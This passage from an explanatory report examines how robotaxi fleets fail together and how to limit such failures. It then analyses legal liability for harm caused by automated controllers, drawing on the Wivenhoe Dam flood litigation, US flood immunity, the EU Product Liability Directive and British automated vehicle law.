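| Operation without a network | More capable software on board, and no human check on some decisions | Would have helped | Would have helped if a lost connection was the cause | Little help |
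| A cap on cars per district | Longer waits and less income | Fewer stalled cars | Fewer stalled cars | Fewer stalled cars |
| Joint exercises | Staff time | Faster clearance | Faster clearance | Faster clearance |

The ability to operate without a network deserves priority because it would have dealt with the December stoppage and, most likely, the one in Wuhan. A car that loses its connection only has to leave the junction or expressway and find somewhere harmless to wait, rather than finish its trip alone. It will sometimes make a wrong decision that an assistant would have corrected. But assistants also make mistakes, as one did in misjudging the school bus in Austin, and they cannot correct a car that is unable to reach them.

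Staging updates takes little effort, but it catches only faults that an update introduces. The power cut and the July traffic jam would have stopped cars running any recent version of the software. Staging also has to cover data. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at emergency call centres. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but not that kind of file. A robotaxi company's maps, weather restrictions and outage messages are also data that can reach every car at once. Outage messages are the hardest to stage because they are useful only if they arrive quickly. The company can at least test their effects in advance and have each message expire after an hour or so unless somebody renews it.

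A cap on the number of cars works even when nobody has foreseen the cause of the failure. Suppose 100 cars stop in a district and one in ten blocks a junction. If each blocked junction has a 1 in 10 chance of lying on a fire engine's route, the route is clear only 35 per cent of the time. With 20 cars, it is clear 81 per cent of the time. The cap has to be fairly low to do much good, and it makes passengers wait longer every day to guard against a rare event. A temporary cap is more attractive, for example around a fireworks display or when a severe storm is forecast. Insurance Journal reports that experts also want to tie permits to fleet size, so that a company must show it can handle an emergency before it adds more cars.

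### The case for one version

There are good arguments for running the same software on every car in a fleet, even though using different software seems the natural way to guard against common-cause failure. Engineers can spend their whole testing budget on one version. Every mile adds to the evidence about that version, whereas each of two versions would need its own 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. When engineers find a fault, a single repair fixes every car, as in Waymo's recalls.

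Different programs can also fail together. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than chance would explain, mostly because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Driving software from two companies may likewise have trouble with the same scene, such as one where a police officer is partly hidden.

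Running more than one version across a fleet still limits the size of a failure. Suppose a single version stops all 1,000 cars once every 27 years. If the fleet were split evenly between two versions, each with its own fault of the same kind, each version would stop 500 cars once every 27 years. The city would have twice as many stoppages, each half as large. The split is worthwhile if 1,000 stopped cars do more than twice the harm of 500, which is likely once ambulances run out of detours, but not if dividing the testing budget makes each version fail three times as often.

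For most operators, the best compromise is one well-tested version with a much simpler fallback, as in the Simplex arrangement for learned controllers. A car could have a small separate program that steers it to the roadside using sensors and a stored map. The program would need its own power supply and at least some sensors that the main system doesn't use, or β would remain high. Cities also get some diversity when several companies run fleets on the same streets, though all of them may use the same mobile network.

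Neither approach removes cars that have already stopped. Joint exercises can show who will tow them and whether dispatchers would again wait on hold for most of an hour, as one did in December. San Francisco officials and Waymo have since agreed that the company relies too much on emergency crews to remove its disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. SFMTA told the commission that "ensuring preparedness for future emergencies is more important than precise attribution". That is reasonable for the fire department, which has to get through whatever the cause, but the commission needs to know why the cars stopped to choose between more assistants, better on-board software and a smaller fleet. It should therefore insist on the stall data that Waymo withheld. A useful exercise would be to switch off the mobile link to a few dozen cars on a quiet Sunday morning, without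 warning the remote staff, and measure how long the streets take to clear.

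## Liability when an automated system causes harm

After the power cut of December 2025, San Francisco's transport agency gave preparing for the next emergency priority over establishing exactly who was to blame. Before a court orders anyone to pay for a flooded house, however, it must determine who caused the harm and on what legal ground they are liable. No flood caused by a learned controller seems to have reached a court yet. The closest precedent concerns four engineers who ran a dam above Brisbane in 2011.

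### One gate and two districts

Suppose software controls a river gate between two districts. In a storm, it holds the gate shut for four hours. This keeps 2,000 homes downstream dry, but the water backs up and floods 300 homes upstream. The sensors and software worked as designed. An upstream householder who wants compensation would face four legal rules.

| Rule | What the householder must prove | Likely result |
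|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator owed a duty of care, failed to take precautions a reasonable operator would have taken, and so caused the damage | Fails if a careful operator would also have shut the gate |
| Product liability | The software was defective, and the defect caused the damage | Fails unless the public could expect safer behaviour from it |
| Strict liability | The operator's activity caused the damage | Succeeds, where the law applies this rule to flood gates |
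| Public immunity | The immunity does not cover this act, or the operator behaved badly enough to lose it | May end the claim before anyone examines the software |

Strict liability for escaping water goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. English courts have since narrowed the rule, especially for public bodies acting under a statute, and Australia's High Court merged it into negligence in 1994. Today the rule would rarely help the upstream householders.

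The law would therefore probably leave 300 upstream households uncompensated for flooding that spared 2,000 others. If each flooded home suffers 50,000 euros of damage, compensating the upstream owners would cost 15 million euros, or 7,500 for each home saved. The flood that the gate prevented would have cost 100 million. A city can promise this compensation in advance, whether or not a court would order it, and has good reason to do so if it chose cost weights that favour the larger district.

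If instead a level sensor had frozen and the downstream homes were never in danger, the householder could argue that the system was defective. A negligence claim would depend on whether a careful operator would have tested the sensor or installed a second one. Immunity might still defeat both claims against a public body.

### The flood at Wivenhoe Dam

Wivenhoe Dam is on the Brisbane River, upstream of the city. It stores drinking water and holds back floods, and the more water it stores, the less room it has for a flood. In 2011 the compromise was to keep the water at 67 metres above sea level and leave the space above that for floods. Just above 75.7 metres, earth plugs in a spillway would start to wash away and release water that nobody could control, and at 80 metres the dam itself might fail.

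Four engineers decided how far to open the gates. Two worked for Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam, one worked for the water company SunWater, and one worked for the State of Queensland. Under their manual, their first priority was to protect the dam, their second was to keep water out of urban areas, and their third was to keep rural bridges open.

The NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) records that the engineers declared a flood event on the morning of 6 January and opened the gates the next afternoon. Until the evening of 9 January, they held releases to about 1,200 to 1,400 cubic metres a second to keep two main bridges open. On 11 January the flow into the dam reached 11,561 cubic metres a second, and they had to release huge amounts of water to save the dam.

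About half of the river's catchment lies below the dam, and the rivers there were also in flood. The flow at the last gauge before the city peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres a second, and urban areas begin to flood at about 4,000. The dam contributed between 39 and 51 per cent of the peak flow, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019).

A sports shop, Rodriguez & Sons, sued Seqwater, SunWater and the State of Queensland on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. The case was heard in New South Wales under Queensland law. In November 2019 the trial judge found all three defendants liable for the negligence of engineers they employed. He held that the engineers had not used rainfall forecasts as the manual required and had failed to prioritise protecting the city over keeping bridges open. He called these "systemic failures to apply the Manual that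 they had drafted", rather than mistakes made in the heat of the moment. Claims in nuisance and trespass failed. The judge assigned 50 per cent of the liability to Seqwater, 30 per cent to SunWater and 20 per cent to the State.

To prove that negligence had caused the damage, the claimants had to show how high the river would have risen with proper operation. Their expert, the engineer Christensen, produced ten simulations, and the judge accepted three. In two of these, the flow still peaked at about 8,300 cubic metres a second. On that basis, the engineers could be blamed for the flooding of a house that floods at 9,000, but not of one that floods at 8,000, which would have flooded anyway. ABC News' *South-east Queensland's worst-hit 2011 flood victims receive nothing from class action* reports that some residents in the worst-affected streets received nothing from the later settlement,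 which followed the same logic.

### A lower standard for a public authority

SunWater and the State settled in April 2021, shortly before the appeal. They agreed to pay about 6,700 claimants 440 million Australian dollars, according to Kennedys' *“Professional Services” exclusion engaged and not confined to claims made by recipient*. This was an average of about 66,000 dollars each, before legal costs. The payment covered their half of the liability, as the litigation funder Omni Bridgeway's *Wivenhoe Dam* explains.

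Seqwater appealed and won in September 2021. It argued mainly that the trial judge had applied the wrong standard. Under section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The appeal judges agreed that this rule covered Seqwater. They also distinguished four grades of conduct.

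| Conduct | Liable in ordinary negligence? | Liable as a Queensland public authority? |
|---|---|---|
| The right course, although somebody might foreseeably suffer harm | No | No |
| An error of judgment that some would have avoided, but not unreasonable | No | No |
| Something a careful person would not have done | Yes | No |
| Something no authority could properly consider reasonable | Yes | Yes |

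The judges accepted that one of Seqwater's engineers should have changed strategy earlier on 9 January, but held that his conduct was not in the worst grade. A breach of the manual alone would not have been enough to put it there. Seqwater's two engineers had followed a strategy set by the senior engineer, who was from SunWater, and all four engineers had broadly agreed on it.

Because of how they ran their case at trial, the claimants had also called no witness to say how another dam operator would have judged the engineers' conduct. Seqwater's complete victory is therefore weaker evidence that the dam was well run than it might seem. InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reported that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022. The settlement stood, so the two employers who had settled paid for their half of the loss. Seqwater, the dam's owner, paid nothing,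 although the trial judge had held it responsible for the other half.

### What a court would ask about a learned controller

Both courts agreed that the engineers had to use rainfall forecasts as well as measurements of rain that had already fallen. The engineers had discretion over how much weight to give an uncertain forecast. A learned controller acquires that weighting in training, so a court would probably examine how its developers represented forecast errors. An operator who used the Hvide Sande controller without first testing it on inaccurate forecasts would find it hard to show that they had taken reasonable care.

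The courts disagreed about what the manual meant. Under it, the engineers' first priority depended on how high they expected the water in the dam to rise. The trial judge thought they had to predict this as if the gates would stay shut. The appeal judges thought that made little sense and gave an example. If the water stands at 68 metres and 500 cubic metres a second flow both in and out for four days, the level does not change. On the trial judge's reading, the engineers would have to ignore the outflow, add about 172 million cubic metres to the predicted volume and stop treating protection of the bridges as their main aim, even though no house was at risk.

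Model predictive control would follow the appeal judges' reading of the manual automatically, because it simulates its own releases. But a developer who turned the manual into a fixed limit or a training penalty would have to choose one reading, perhaps without noticing the other. The appeal judges treated the manual as guidance for engineers, not as law, and were ready to accept any reading that a flood engineer could reasonably adopt. A court might show a developer similar tolerance, but only if the developer had consulted a flood engineer.

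Agreement among experienced engineers counted in Seqwater's favour. Agreement among four copies of the same program would prove nothing, because they would agree even if the program were wrong. A defendant that relied on an automated system would do better to show the court what trained operators, the old rules and an independently built model would have done with the same readings.

The appeal judges also judged the engineers by what they could have known at the time. Hindsight is a particular danger with software, because a claimant's expert can rerun a controller with slightly different weights until one version would have prevented the flooding of the claimant's house. To be fair to the developers, a court should ask whether they had a good reason to prefer that version before the flood.

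A court could judge a neural network controller by the commands it sent, even if nobody can explain the network's decisions. The NSW Court of Appeal took this approach with the Brisbane engineers. By the time of the trial they remembered little of what they had been thinking, and the trial judge rejected much of their evidence as self-justifying. The Court of Appeal held that the test was what they had done, given what they knew or ought to have known.

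### Immunity for flood works in the United States

American law protects the federal government more strongly. After the great Mississippi flood of 1927, Congress passed the Flood Control Act of 1928, which provides that the United States bears "no liability of any kind" for damage from floods or flood waters. In *United States v. James* (1986), the Supreme Court applied this immunity to claims involving people swept through dam gates while using reservoirs for recreation. In 2008 a federal judge dismissed claims over the floodwalls that failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, although he severely criticised the Army Corps of Engineers, which had built them.

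Immunity under the 1928 Act depends on the character of the water that did the damage and the purpose of its release. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Central Green v. United States* (2001), in which the owner of a pistachio orchard complained of leaks from a federal canal in California. The Court held that the canal's place in a flood-control project did not settle whether the government was immune. If software opened a federal gate in dry weather to supply farms and flooded a field, the Act might not apply.

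The government would still have a second defence, the discretionary-function exception, which protects decisions that involve judgment about public policy. This exception defeated the claims over a shipping channel that had worsened the Katrina flood. But it does not protect officials who disobey a specific instruction. It would probably cover the decision to buy a learned controller, but probably not a failure to stop the controller from breaking a binding rule in the operating manual.

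Property owners can also avoid the 1928 Act by claiming that the government has taken their land for public use, for which the Constitution requires compensation. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, two federal dams near Houston held back water that flooded homes upstream. A trial court ruled in 2019 that this was a taking. A takings claim fits the two-district example better than a negligence claim, because the owners do not have to show that anyone made a mistake.

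The Flood Control Act of 1928 gives immunity only to the federal government. A city has whatever immunity its state grants, and the company that sold the software does not automatically share the government's immunity.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update while the software is under its control. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

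The new liability covers death, injury and damage to property, except property used only for business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that it does not cover purely financial losses. An upstream householder could therefore claim for a ruined kitchen, but a business like Rodriguez & Sons could not claim for its stock or lost sales and would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once they have presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When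 technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

A flood gate that closes on a calm day because of a software error has obviously malfunctioned. It is less clear whether a gate has malfunctioned if it closes in a storm and floods the smaller of two districts, so the householder would need to show that the software should have behaved differently. The disclosed evidence might include tests in which the developers saw the same outcome and did nothing about it.

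A directive takes effect through national law, and some countries are late. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government still had not put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private manufacturer, though the state may have to pay for losses its delay causes.

The directive also does little for a claim against a city that only operates software made by someone else, so for now the upstream householder gets more help in suing the software company than in suing the city. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw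 the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back.

### Who pays when a driverless car crashes

Great Britain has a simpler rule for vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person. An injured cyclist, for example, would not have to show that the software was defective or that anyone had been careless, though the compensation would be reduced if the cyclist was partly to blame. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

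The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with responsibility for how the car drives separately from compensation. A company must answer to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person who may have to take over cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences committed while the car drives itself. This division is sensible because an injured cyclist can be paid within months, even if the insurer and the manufacturer argue about code for years. The legislation is still incomplete, so courts have had little chance to interpret the scheme. One likely dispute is over what it means for a car to "cause" an accident, for example when it stops correctly and a cyclist runs into it.

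The United States has no equivalent national scheme. An injured person normally sues under state law and must prove negligent operation or a defective product. California requires companies to show that they can pay at least 5 million dollars in damages, so money is available, but a claim can still fail. A company such as Waymo often both develops the software and operates the cars, which helps claimants because there are fewer defendants to blame one another.

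Many serious claims end in private settlements. Cruise reportedly paid between 8 and 12 million dollars to the woman its robotaxi dragged in San Francisco in 2023. A settlement compensates the victim but produces no ruling on how courts should judge the software. A regulatory recall doesn't produce one either, because it fixes the cars without determining who is liable.

The best-known verdict against a carmaker, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerns Autopilot, which assists a driver who must keep watching the road. In 2019 a driver using it in Florida looked away to pick up his phone, and the car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. It ordered Tesla to pay about 243 million dollars, including 200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict. A company could not shift blame to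 a driver in this way if the car were driverless, because nobody inside would have to watch the road.

### Whether anyone is responsible when AI decides

When an automated system causes harm, a court can ask whether people carefully chose the controller, its limits and its tests. Product liability and the British insurance scheme do not require a blameworthy person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over what they do to be fairly blamed for it, but this is too strong as a general claim about the law.

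The Brisbane case shows a narrower gap in liability. The trial judge held each employer liable for the negligence of its own engineers. Software is not an employee, so a bad decision by a controller does not automatically make its operator liable in the same way. Seqwater's engineers also benefited from having followed the strategy of the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater. If software had set the strategy, they could have made the same argument, but there would have been no employer to pay for the software's mistake. A court might close this gap by treating every movement of the gate as the authority's own act, but it would be safer for legislators to make that rule explicit.

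A body with a non-delegable duty must ensure that care is taken even when it hires someone else to do the work. Hospitals and schools often have such duties, but neither cities nor their residents can be sure whether a court will find that a city has one. In *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Montgomery* (2007), Australia's High Court held that a council had no such duty to a pedestrian injured through a road contractor's carelessness. A city that lets software run its flood gates could settle the question by accepting legal responsibility to residents for the result, whoever wrote the software.

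The contract between a city and its supplier determines how they divide the cost of compensation. Suppose a city has to pay 50 million euros and its contract limits the supplier's liability to 2 million. Unless the city has another claim, its taxpayers bear the other 48 million. A limit that low also gives the supplier little financial reason to prevent a rare disaster. The contract cannot take away residents' rights against the manufacturer under the EU directive.

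Insurance can also fail to cover the harm. SunWater asked its insurers to cover its share of the Brisbane settlement, but they refused because its general-liability policy excluded professional services provided for a fee. SunWater argued that it had only supplied staff, but it lost at every level, according to *High Court rejects SunWater Wivenhoe dispute appeal application*. Randazzo (2023), in *Insurer permitted to invoke professional liability exclusion clause*, notes that such an exclusion also applies to claims from people who never bought the service. SunWater's basic policy included professional cover, but its additional layers covered only general liability, as Barry Nilsson's *Liberty wins on "professional services" exclusion clause* explains. A city that hires a company to run its flood software should therefore check which part of the company's insurance would pay for a flood,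 and up to what amount.

All of these arrangements depend on records. In Brisbane, situation reports, an event log and saved computer runs showed what the engineers knew each day. For a learned controller, an adequate log would contain the sensor readings and forecasts as they arrived, the exact software version, each command the controller proposed, each command the gates carried out, and the times when a shield or a person intervened. The Hvide Sande controller would produce a new version every six hours, or 1,460 a year, and the operator would have to keep them all. If the system uses a language model, the operator must also save each reply, because replies can vary.

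The EU directive only partly prevents manufacturers from avoiding disclosure by keeping poor records, because it requires them to disclose only the evidence they actually have. Cities should therefore require the log in the contract and keep their own copy where the supplier cannot access it. They also need to keep it for a long time. The Brisbane claimants sued three and a half years after the flood, and their case against Seqwater ended more than eleven years after it.
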